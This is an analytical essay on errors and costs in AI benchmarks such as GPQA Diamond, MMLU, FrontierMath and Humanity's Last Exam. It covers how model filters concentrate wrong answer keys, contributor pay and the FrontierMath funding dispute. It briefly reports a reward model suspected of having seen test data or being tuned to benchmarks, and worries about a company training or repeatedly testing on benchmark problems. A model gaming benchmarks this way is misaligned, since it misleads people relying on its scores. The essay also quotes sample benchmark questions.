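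The way they found the errors may explain part of that reversal. They used ResNet-50's predictions to pick out images with suspect labels, and an image entered the corrected set when most human reviewers preferred the suggested label to the original. This gave ResNet-50 and similar models an advantage on that set. Still, the experiment shows that a ranking can stay the same simply because there are too few faulty items to change it, even if models handle those items differently.

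By the formula, a weaker model outscores a stronger one when its extra matches with wrong keys exceed its deficit on the sound items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports an extreme case, in which a model matched 78% of the suspected wrong keys on a group of benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It was a reward model, which developers use to rate other models' replies, and the benchmarks asked which of several replies was best. The researchers suspect that the model had seen the test data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. They saw no such effect for reward models on factual multiple-choice questions.

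If 6% of GPQA Diamond's questions were faulty, a model with a 40-point advantage on those questions would gain 2.4 points overall, enough to beat a rival that is up to 2.6 points better on the sound questions. If 26% were faulty, it could beat a rival that is 14 points better on the sound questions. A low error rate therefore doesn't threaten rankings when the gaps between models are wide, but it could change the order near the top of Diamond, where a point and a half separates several models.

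Wrong answer keys that cluster in one subject can also change a ranking, even if every model has the same *b*. Imagine a test with 100 chemistry and 100 biology questions, in which 20 of the chemistry keys are wrong and no model matches any of them. With correct keys, model A would get 95% in chemistry and 80% in biology, and model B would get 85% and 89%, so A should win by 175 to 174. With the wrong keys, A gets 76 chemistry and 80 biology questions right, while B gets 68 and 89, so B wins by 157 to 156. Deleting the 20 questions leaves B ahead, because chemistry then counts for less than biology. To restore the order, the makers would have to correct or replace those questions.

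Errors in MMLU often cluster by subject. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but in virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. They also report dramatic changes in rank when they exclude the flawed questions. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model moves from 16th to first.

That comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier rank is among all the models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and the later one is among only ten. Among those ten, Llama still makes a big jump, from eighth to joint first. But only 43 of the 100 virology questions checked were sound, and the ten models' scores on them correspond to between 37 and 40 right answers, a difference of three questions between the best and the worst. With so few questions left, the new ranking is hardly more trustworthy than the old one.

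Faulty questions can't explain another of the paper's results. In human sexuality, GPT-4 scores 91% on all questions but only 43% on the sound ones. By the formula, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to produce that drop, and even in virology only 57% were. The two scores probably come from runs that differed in some other way, such as how often the model declined to answer.

Rankings are most likely to change substantially when all the models score near the maximum. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. The paper puts the share of invalid questions at about 5%, though the annotations it uses mark 88 of 997 as invalid, nearly 9%. Either figure is large compared with the gaps between models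 that all score around 95%. According to Kang, fixing bugs in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified changes 24% of the rankings.

Luck alone can make one of two equally good models score higher. If both models answer every sound question on Diamond correctly and guess independently on its 12 faulty ones, their scores will differ in about four cases out of five.

Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions in the pattern of models' answers, much as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* does. Researchers who summarise a model by its average score assume, often without saying so, that the benchmark measures a single ability. If it does, results on each question should correlate positively with the total score, and a question with a low or negative correlation is suspect. Truong's team applied such tests to nine benchmarks and gave the most suspicious questions to experts,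 who found clear flaws in up to 84% of them.

The method is cheap, but it can miss faulty questions. If strong models are better than weak ones at guessing what a careless writer meant, a faulty question will correlate with the total score just as a sound one does. The method can also flag a sound question because it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark does not, which is a real possibility for a test that combines biology, physics and chemistry in one score.

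## 2024–2025: FrontierMath pays mathematicians for unpublished problems

Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems, even with ample thinking time.

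Unlike GPQA's multiple-choice answers, FrontierMath's are almost impossible to guess, so when a model's answer matches the answer key, that is much stronger evidence that the key is right. If a model and a problem's writer separately arrive at the same twelve-digit number, it is almost certainly correct, unless both made the same mistake. But a model that solves 2% of 300 problems confirms only six answers, so in 2024 Epoch AI had to rely on people to check the rest.

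### What the reviewers had to check

One published sample problem involves Artin's primitive root conjecture, an open question in number theory. Another is to find a degree-19 polynomial with particular algebraic properties.

Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. They checked that the answer was correct and the wording unambiguous, and they assessed the difficulty rating. They also had to judge whether a solver could reach the answer by a shortcut or by spotting a pattern.

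That last check is hard because, although a solver won't guess a twelve-digit answer at random, it may get the answer by solving an easier problem that happens to have the same one. Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, describes models doing this at a meeting of FrontierMath contributors. He calls it getting the right answer for the wrong reason, and says mathematicians would probably fail such a solution in an exam.

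Because the problems were unpublished, reviewers couldn't compare the answers with the literature, which is the easiest way to catch a mistake. Secrecy made checking even harder. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss problems by email or work on them in Overleaf or Colab, two online tools that many researchers use. Strangers on Twitter found the faulty quantum-channel question in GPQA because they could read it, but at first outsiders could read only five FrontierMath problems.

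Besiroglu and colleagues don't say whether reviewers solved each problem themselves or only read the writer's solution. Reading a solution is quicker but a much weaker test.

### What a problem cost

*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a critical post about the project, puts the fee at around $300 to $1,000. The same range appears in Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, a job advertisement for up to three writers with a doctorate in mathematics or equivalent knowledge. Full-time writers would get $2,000 a month, plus $300 for each of the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for each of the hardest. The advertisement doesn't name the benchmark, so it may have been for a related project.

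Epoch AI expected a full-time writer to earn about $10,000 a month, which means about $8,000 in fees. The table shows what that implies for a 160-hour working month.

| Fee per question | Questions a month | Hours per question | Total cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 27 | 6 | $375 |
| $500 | 16 | 10 | $625 |
| $1,000 | 8 | 20 | $1,250 |

The hourly rate comes to $62.50, well below the nearly $100 that GPQA's experts earned. Each question still cost more because it took 6 to 20 hours, compared with the half hour Rein budgeted for writing a GPQA question.

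Those hours include checking other writers' questions, which was required but earned no fees. A writer who earns $8,000 in fees over 160 hours makes $50 an hour, so a careful five-hour review of a colleague's problem costs the reviewer $250 in lost fees. This is close to the situation Jin and colleagues warn about, in which a reviewer gains nothing by being thorough. Paying more for difficult problems also encouraged writers to produce the ones that are hardest to check.

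Epoch AI offered a bounty for finding errors and planned to increase it, but Besiroglu and colleagues don't give the amount. If 1 problem in 20 is faulty and a five-hour review always finds the fault, a reviewer has to work through 20 problems, on average, to earn one bounty. The bounty would have to be $5,000 to make up for the lost fees.

By the same calculation, having a second mathematician solve 300 problems from scratch, at five hours each, would take 1,500 hours and cost about $94,000. Writing the problems would have cost between $112,500 and $375,000. Epoch AI could therefore have afforded a blind check of the whole set in principle, but it would have added a quarter or more to the cost, and Epoch AI would have had to find the specialists.

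FrontierMath's total budget is not public. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, estimated $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems and a project leader paid $200,000 a year for seven months. But those assumptions match Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, an advertisement for a separate project with easier problems, some at high-school competition level. FrontierMath had 300 questions at the time, so the commenter probably counted too many problems. The figures earlier in this section leave out Epoch AI's own staff, the second reviews and the bounties, so they are too low as a total.

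### The $7,500 problems

The first 300 problems fall into three tiers, roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level. In 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Epoch AI at first had trouble finding people to write problems. Asok recounts that many mathematicians had never heard of the organisation and didn't believe its offer of money for suitable problems, and that others weren't interested in the payment. Rein had the same trouble with leading scientists when he made GPQA. Epoch AI therefore invited mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for the weekend of 17 and 18 May 2025. It paid each of them $1,500 and covered their travel and lodging.

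The reward for a successful problem was larger. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that a mathematician earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. The 30 people who attended found 10 such problems. If all 10 earned the reward, prizes and stipends for the weekend came to $120,000 before travel, or $12,000 a problem. That total is about the same as GPQA's whole budget.

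If Epoch AI paid a $7,500 prize for each of the 50 Tier 4 problems, the prizes alone cost $375,000, as much as the highest estimate for writing the first 300 problems. Epoch AI hasn't confirmed that it paid this amount for all 50.

Epoch AI doesn't say how many months Tier 4 took either, but it took at least four, because mathematicians were already discussing the requests at a conference in Seattle in January 2025. Scientific American's account suggests a later start, after April 2025, when o4-mini had solved around 20% of the earlier problems.

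Ken Ono, a number theorist who was one of the judges that weekend, told Scientific American that he had posed what experts would recognise as an open, PhD-level problem and watched the model solve it in about ten minutes. Asok, whose post draws on comments from five other mathematicians, is less enthusiastic. He says that the models searched the literature and did standard calculations well, but showed no aptitude for geometric reasoning. In some branches of combinatorics they failed on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even with hints. He also says the meeting wasn't secret in any dramatic sense.

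Paying only for problems that the model fails is a model filter, a rule that accepts a question only if current AI models fail to give the writer's answer. This keeps out easy problems, but a problem with a wrong answer key always passes, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose mathematicians draft 100 problems, 5 of them with wrong keys, and the model solves 60% of the other 95. The filter accepts 38 problems with correct keys and all 5 with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to 12%. If the model solved 90% of the 95, the error rate would rise to about 34%.

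The participants had some protection against this. They could read the model's reasoning, which might show a writer that the model's different answer was right. Five senior mathematicians, one for each field, also judged the problems. But a writer with $7,500 at stake has little reason to look for a mistake in an answer key that the model has just failed to match.

### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, apart from a pilot that the investor Nat Friedman paid for. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has all the problem statements and solutions except 50 solutions that Epoch AI withheld to test OpenAI's models independently.

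Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. An outside team would therefore need OpenAI's agreement to recheck the 300 commissioned problems, whereas anyone could hire experts to recheck GPQA Diamond, as Recchia and colleagues did.

Fifty problems give only an imprecise score. By the standard-error formula that Miller uses, a model that scores 25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 37%. Anyone who has the statements can also pay a mathematician to work out the missing solutions. For Tier 4, Epoch AI went further and withheld from OpenAI both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on all 48, the model solved, at least once, five of the 20 withheld problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI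 had seen. The sample is too small to settle whether access helped, but there is no sign that it did.

Contributors knew little of this at the start. The first version of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, and the same day Epoch AI added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the connection. The contractor believed most of them had thought that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

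Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and had not said which one. Fortune (2025) also reported the exchange.

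The contract only partly explains the silence. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It needed OpenAI's permission only to name the company in public. It asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before o3 appeared. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work.

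Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some readers wanted the promise in writing, but one contributor doubted that this would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was kept. Others worried more about repeated testing than about training, because a company that can run the benchmark whenever it likes can use it to choose between experimental versions of a model. A commenter on the other critical post replied that OpenAI could easily have hired mathematicians to make a similar test. That seems right, given the prices above, though it doesn't excuse the failure to inform the contributors.

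At least one mathematician had guessed that OpenAI was behind the project and drafted an email to withdraw. The mathematician never sent it and later thought staying had been the right decision.

Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that the held-back problems already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the set was still in development. Epoch AI therefore couldn't yet verify o3's 25% score by testing the model on problems whose answers OpenAI had never had. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

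### One problem in twenty

To estimate how many mistakes its reviewers had missed, Epoch AI sent a random subsample of the problems to a second review. About 1 in 20 of those problems had errors that needed correcting.

Besiroglu and colleagues don't give the size of the subsample in their announcement, and the uncertainty in the error rate depends heavily on it. One faulty problem in a sample of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 25%, while five in 100 gives about 2% to 11%.

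The second reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems they sampled, but they may have missed some. If they caught only half of the flawed problems, the true error rate was 10%. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If that update covered the same problems and used the same definition of an error, the second reviewers had caught only about one flawed problem in eight.

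According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the share of research-level problems in the benchmark rose from 25% in late November 2024 to 40% by the end of February 2025. The 1-in-20 error estimate predates this change, and harder problems probably contain more mistakes.

In a later analysis of how many of the problems models could solve, Epoch AI gave a different figure for the original release. It had first estimated an error rate of 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answer keys and faults in the checking code. By the time of the analysis, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it assumed 10% to be cautious. That was sensible, because the 2% left out any errors nobody had found.

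A competition for humans provided a small independent check of FrontierMath's answers. Epoch AI invited about forty people, some strong undergraduates and some subject experts, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It split them into eight teams and gave them four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems, with web access. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $70,000 for the competition and for further testing of models. Together, the teams solved 8 of the 23 problems. Because the answers are hard to guess, FrontierMath's answers to those eight are very probably right. Its answers to the other 15 may also be right, since most of the 23 problems were research-level and the teams had little time. The competition took about 180 person-hours, or more than 22 for each confirmed answer.

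In the 2024 announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues described an error rate of 1 in 20 as comparable to those of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet. That is close to the roughly 6% that Northcutt and colleagues had measured for ImageNet. But reviewers are likely to miss a much larger share of the errors in FrontierMath than in ImageNet, because far fewer people can check a research-level answer in algebraic geometry than can check the label on a photograph.

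## 2024–2025: Humanity's Last Exam collects questions by open call

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found the writers for Humanity's Last Exam through a contest, whereas GPQA's makers paid experts by the hour and FrontierMath's paid a fee for each acceptable problem. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced the contest on 16 September 2024, with a deadline of 1 November and a $500,000 prize pool funded by Scale AI.

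The top 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each, so each group would get half of the pool. Anyone with an accepted question could also become an author of the resulting paper, and people with more questions in the set would be listed higher. The organisers strongly encouraged contributors to have at least five years in a technical job or to be doctoral students or above. They had found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models.

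Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | over 70,000 |
| Questions that passed and went to human review | about 13,000 |
| Candidates left after the first round of review | 6,000 |
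| Questions in the first public release | 3,000 |
| Questions in the final public set, April 2025 | 2,500 |

Most of these figures come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the 3,000 comes from Scale AI's announcement of the first results. Elsewhere, Phan and colleagues say the public set had 2,700 questions before the last corrections. That figure probably describes a version between the two. The organisers also kept a smaller private set to detect models that had memorised the public answers.

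Each question first had to pass a model filter. A contributor entered the question and its answer in a web form, and software put the question to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question, which had five or more options, could go forward even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. sweenesm (2025), a contributor who described the process on a forum, remembers holding back any question that at least one model answered correctly.

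If a model answered correctly, the contributor could change the question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts probably include many versions of the same question.

Human reviewers then read the 13,000 questions that had passed. Phan and colleagues recruited these reviewers from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance experts. All had a graduate degree in their field, such as a master's, a doctorate or a law degree. They picked questions from that field, scored them against a rubric and suggested improvements. Each question got one to three reviews in this round.

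Phan and colleagues estimated in their instructions that a review would take three to five minutes, which matched the five-minute limit on verifying a solution. One published sample question gives the Hebrew text of a verse from Psalm 104 and asks for every syllable that ends in a consonant sound, according to the latest research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. In five minutes, a Hebrew scholar could judge whether the question is clear and the explanation sounds reasonable. Working through the verse and consulting the research would take much longer. GPQA's validators had only about fifteen minutes, but they had to produce their own answer.

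In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved or rejected the questions that had done best in the first. They seem to have been mainly choosing among good candidates, so a well-written question with a wrong answer could easily get through.

As a last check after the release, the organisers offered the public rewards for reporting major errors until 21 March 2025. Under its terms, Scale AI did not guarantee payment for any particular report, rewarded only the first person to report an error, and disqualified anyone who posted it publicly. Confirming that an answer was right earned nothing. Phan and colleagues also had students solve a sample of the questions in full, and settled disputed answers with the students and the original writers. This was the only step before April 2025 in which people other than the writers systematically worked out answers for themselves.

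The organisers removed questions that people had correctly reported as having errors, along with questions that were easy to look up, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. The drop from 2,700 questions to 2,500 therefore doesn't measure how many were wrong.

### What $200 a question leaves out

The $500,000 prize pool comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, less than GPQA's average of about $268. But GPQA's figure covers both writing and checking the questions, while the $200 covers only prizes.

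Most of the writing was unpaid. There were 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no money, and more if any prizes went to questions in the private set. Contributors also wrote thousands of questions that passed the model filter but failed human review. Averaged over all 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, the prize pool comes to about $38 a question, or 23 minutes of an expert's time at GPQA's rate of $100 an hour.

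A rough calculation based on guesses gives an idea of the missing costs. Suppose each of the 13,000 questions took an hour to write and got two five-minute reviews, and everyone's time was worth $100 an hour. Suppose also the software sent each of the 70,000 attempts to four models, at ten cents a time.

| Item | Total | Per public question |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (13,000 hours) | $1,300,000 | $520 |
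| First-round reviews (2,167 hours) | $217,000 | $87 |
| Model calls (280,000) | $28,000 | $11 |
| Total | $1,545,000 | $618 |

The prizes have no separate row because they paid for part of the writing. On these assumptions, the contributors did about $800,000 worth of unpaid work. If a question took half an hour to write, as Rein budgeted for GPQA, the total falls to about $358 per public question. Both totals leave out the organisers' staff, the second round of review, the student audit and the rewards for error reports.

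An open call is cheap for the organisers mainly because many contributors work unpaid or only for authorship credit. It may also attract people whom an hourly rate would not. Rein found that the best experts rarely need the extra income, and authorship of a widely read paper may appeal to them more. But credit for writing a question doesn't give anyone a reason to spend three hours checking someone else's.

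### How a model filter concentrates wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam applied a model filter to every question. As with FrontierMath's $7,500 problems, such a filter removes the sound questions that models can solve but keeps nearly all questions with wrong answer keys.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) have wrong answer keys, and that the models solve 760 (80%) of the 950 sound ones. The filter rejects those 760 and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 questions with wrong keys. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240) without any new errors.

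In general, let *e* be the error rate before filtering, *a* the share of sound questions that at least one model solves, and *b* the share of faulty questions on which at least one model gives the keyed answer. Then:

error rate after the filter = e · (1 − b) / [ e · (1 − b) + (1 − e) · (1 − a) ]

With *b* at zero, the result depends only on how many mistakes the writers make and how good the models are:

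| Sound questions the models solve | 2% wrong keys before | 5% wrong keys before | 10% wrong keys before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 9% | 21% | 36% |
| 90% | 17% | 34% | 53% |

The error rate rises quickly as the models improve. If they solve 95% of the sound questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong, slightly more than half of the questions that pass have wrong keys. Using several models also makes the filter stricter, because a short-answer question is rejected if any model answers it correctly. Four models that each solve 60% of the sound questions might together solve 80%.

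The calculation assumes that no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the question's writer. That is nearly true when the answer is a long number, but less so when the writer's mistake is a common one. If at least one model makes the writer's mistake on a quarter of the questions with wrong keys, the filter rejects those questions too, and the error rate after filtering is 16% instead of 21%. The calculation also ignores that a model will sometimes miss a question it can usually solve. This lets some easy questions with correct keys through the filter, which lowers the error rate. It did happen, since o1 was one of the models in the filter and still got 8% of the finished benchmark right.

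About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter, or 19%, close to the 24% in the example. If every attempt had been a separate question and every question with a wrong key had passed, the filter would have multiplied the error rate by 70,000 / 13,000, or 5.4, raising it from 5% to 27%. But contributors could rework a question that a model had solved, so there were fewer questions than attempts. With 35,000 separate questions, the rate would have risen from 5% to about 13%. Nobody has published the error rate before filtering, so these figures show only how large the effect could be.

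The reviewers then had to bring the error rate back down. In the example, they would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys, without rejecting any sound questions, to return it to 5%. If they found half, it would still be nearly 12%. Rejecting weak questions for other reasons lowers the error rate only if those questions are more likely than the rest to have wrong keys. Finding four-fifths of the wrong keys is hard for a reviewer who has five minutes and can see the writer's explanation.

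Some older evidence suggests that such filters select doubtful questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes experiments that used models to remove the easy examples from two existing datasets. The stronger the model, the less human annotators had agreed on the answers to the remaining examples. The researchers could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The same uncertainty applies to any question from Humanity's Last Exam that every model has missed.

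When Zhai and colleagues later corrected Humanity's Last Exam items that had a faulty question or answer, models' accuracy on those items rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. This shows that many of the items had looked hard only because they were faulty. It doesn't show how many faults got in because of the filter, since the models tested were newer than the ones used in the filter.

Two of the organisers' later improvements probably raised the share of wrong keys, as the filter did. First, they compared models with and without web search, inspected each question that a model answered correctly only when it could search, and removed those with easily found answers. This made sense for a test of expertise, but a search that leads a model to the writer's answer is also good evidence that the answer is right, so this step removed some of the best-confirmed keys. The organisers now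 maintain an updated version, HLE-Rolling. In its September 2026 edition, Phan and colleagues replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Questions with wrong keys never look easy, so this step left them in place. They also spent a year correcting questions with the help of outside experts, which may more than make up for this.

The filter also affects comparisons between models. In the 2021 experiments, a model almost always dropped in the ranking when researchers used it to choose the questions. sweenesm points out that DeepSeek-R1 came out after the deadline for prizes, so it played no part in filtering most of the questions. R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 8.0%, but the difference is well within the sampling error, and R1's score covers only the questions without images. Even a larger lead would have been hard to interpret, because the organisers had rejected questions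 that o1 could answer and kept those that only R1 could answer.

### What the prizes rewarded

A model can fail a question because the question is deep, because it contains a trap, because its wording is unclear or because its writer got the answer wrong. The submission form did not distinguish between these reasons.

As with FrontierMath's prizes, even an honest writer had little reason to recheck an answer that the models had failed to match. A chemist would probably recheck a calculation if four colleagues disagreed with it, but in this contest disagreement from four models looked like success. A contributor who rechecked and corrected a wrong answer might find that the models could solve the question, making it ineligible for submission.

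The rewards also favoured quantity. A contributor could spend ten hours on one original research problem or on ten questions about obscure facts. Reviewers would spend about the same few minutes on each question, and ten accepted questions would place the contributor higher in the author list than one. The guidelines explicitly allowed questions about precise historical details, trivia and local customs. Such questions are legitimate, and models do miss them, but failing to recall a fact known to a few hundred people is a different weakness from being unable to follow a long argument.

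The organisers encouraged contributors to revise a question, for instance by adding answer options, when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to deal with lucky guesses, but it also tempts contributors to keep adjusting a question until the models happen to fail. Each added option must be definitely wrong, which gives the writer another chance to make a mistake.

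For one question, sweenesm chose a topic in materials science where later work had corrected false ideas in the literature, expecting that this would make it harder for models. Such a question can be an excellent test of whether a model knows the correction or repeats the old mistake. It is also risky, because the question's writer may be the one relying on outdated papers, and a reviewer would have to know the history of the dispute to tell. The organisers did not accept this question, for reasons that sweenesm never learned, but they accepted another by the same writer on sintering, the process of fusing a powder by heating it.

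Some of the rules did encourage better questions. Scale AI told contributors to avoid trick questions and to write answers that other experts in the field would accept. The organisers judged the prizes themselves, so they could reward quality and novelty, and the $5,000 prizes gave contributors a reason to write something better than trivia. Each submission carried its writer's name and institution, so a careless mistake could be embarrassing. These rules probably discouraged obvious tricks, but they would have done much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a judge who can't verify an answer may be impressed by a question that every model gets confidently wrong.

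### The organisers' case

The organisers had good reasons to use a filter. Days before their call, OpenAI had released a model that, by Scale AI's account, scored close to the maximum on all the most popular benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already seen scores rise quickly on MATH, a set of competition problems he released in 2021. The best model scored below 10% at release, and within three years models scored above 90%. A new benchmark on which models already scored 60% might have been useful for only a few months.

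Experts are also poor at predicting which questions models will get wrong. The undergraduates whose questions turned out too easy presumably thought they were difficult, and Ken Ono probably thought the same of the problem he posed in Berkeley. With a filter, writers find out immediately whether a question is hard enough. The filter also saves reviewers' time. Reviewing all 70,000 attempts once, at five minutes each, would have taken more than 5,800 hours, compared with about 1,100 for the 13,000 that passed.

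Questions that stumped the models went through two rounds of human review. Phan and colleagues write that this was because such questions may be merely adversarial, confusing machines without testing advanced knowledge. They also say that the low scores at release were partly by design, and that small improvements from near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The organizers recruited widely because, they argued, no single team could plan a test of the limits of human knowledge. They wanted the broadest group of experts ever assembled, and invited any question whose writer would be impressed if an AI could solve it. One published sample involves translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. A project that hired writers subject by subject would be unlikely to budget for Palmyrene. But an open call reflects the subjects that volunteers happen to know. Mathematics makes up 41%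 of the final set, compared with 9% for the humanities and social sciences together.

These are good arguments for the filter and the open call, but they don't explain why the organisers spent so little on verifying answers afterwards. At Rein's rates, having two experts answer each of the 2,500 final questions, taking fifteen minutes apiece, would have cost about $125,000, a quarter of the prize pool. Many questions would have needed more time, and for some the right experts would have been hard to find.

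Even a smaller budget could have achieved a lot, because the filter produced evidence about which answers might be wrong. To apply it, the organisers had to collect several models' answers to every question. Models that don't know an answer usually give different wrong ones. When they all gave the same answer and the question's writer gave another, the models may have shared a misconception, or the writer's answer may have been wrong. The organisers should have sent those questions to a second expert first, without the writer's answer.

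## 2025–2026: Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam and their different error rates

FutureHouse, which develops AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and human experts to compare the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam with published research. It reported that the research directly contradicted the official answer to 29% of the questions. By late July 2025, it had published a list of 149 questions whose answers it trusted.

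The benchmark's organisers then did their own recheck and reported disagreement on 18% of similar questions and 15.4% of the whole set. In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba published a corrected version that left only 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged. These figures differ largely because each team counted different things as faults.

### How FutureHouse checked the answers

FutureHouse's agent, Crow, is based on its PaperQA2 software. *PaperQA2* (Rodriques, 2024) describes how the software finds papers, extracts useful passages, follows citations from one paper to another and writes an answer. For the audit, the agent apparently did the searching, while outside chemists and biologists judged the official answers and the writers' explanations.

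The experts were needed because the agent makes mistakes. In an earlier test, FutureHouse had PaperQA2 look for contradictions in the biology literature, and human experts confirmed 70% of those it reported. If the agent alone had flagged 29% of the exam questions and been right 70% of the time, only about 20% of the exam questions would have had a real contradiction.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) found that published research contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation. Of the 321 answers, roughly 93 were contradicted, 160 were supported and 64 were nuanced (the exact shares add up to slightly less than 100%). The trusted list has 149 questions, slightly fewer than the number with supported answers.

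An answer can contradict the literature and still be right, because papers go out of date and the organisers had accepted questions based on their writers' unpublished experiments. But some of the disputable questions must also be faulty, because a question with two defensible answers has no single right one. If all of them were faulty, the error rate would be about 49%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the 29% as "incorrect or misleading", a looser description than FutureHouse's definition.

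FutureHouse gives its 29% a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points, which is hard to reproduce. The usual formula gives a margin of 5.0 points for 321 questions, and a margin of 3.7 would take about 580 questions, more than the audit covered. However, 3.7 points is one standard error for a sample of 150 questions, so FutureHouse may have had its experts judge about 150 questions and mislabelled the standard error as a 95% interval. In that case, the real 95% interval would be about 24% to 34%, after adjusting for the sample being nearly half of the 321 questions.

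Either way, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that an expert misjudged an answer or that another team would have classified a contradicted answer as disputable.

### Oganesson, ampoules and snakeflies

One question FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas made up the smallest percentage of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, element 118. To reach it, a solver has to treat every element in the last column of the periodic table as a noble gas, know that physicists first made oganesson in 2002, and count a few atoms in a laboratory as terrestrial matter.

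FutureHouse disputes two of these steps. Physicists have made only five atoms of oganesson and have measured none of its properties. Calculations predict it would be a solid, and some chemists think it is too reactive to be called noble. Peer-reviewed lists of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. Without oganesson, the answer would be radon.

A chemist who defines noble gases by their column in the periodic table could still defend the answer key, so this looks more like an ambiguous question than a wrong answer. FutureHouse also objects, fairly, that the question is trivia and not doctoral-level research, but that doesn't make the question faulty.

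The second example is a clearer mistake. The question is how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. In the explanation, the question's writer concedes that immediate use is best practice but cites a one-hour limit in the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the relevant chapter and concluded that the limit applies to single-dose vials, not ampoules. An independent expert agreed that the right answer is to use the ampoule immediately. The distinction makes sense because a needle can pierce a vial's rubber stopper, but an ampoule is sealed glass that has to be broken open.

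FutureHouse found a likely source of the error, a slide on the website of California's pharmacy regulator that could be read as applying the one-hour limit to ampoules. AI research tools often make the same mistake, so a model with web access can be marked correct by finding the same misleading slide as the question's writer. A reviewer with five minutes would have seen a confident explanation that cited the right document and answered the obvious objection.

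FutureHouse's case is weaker for a question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The official answer is nectar. The question's writer says several papers report this, and rules out most of the other options because they are species from New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly. FutureHouse found reports of related insects feeding on nectar, but none of snakeflies doing so. It also cites a study of insects' stomach contents that found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar.

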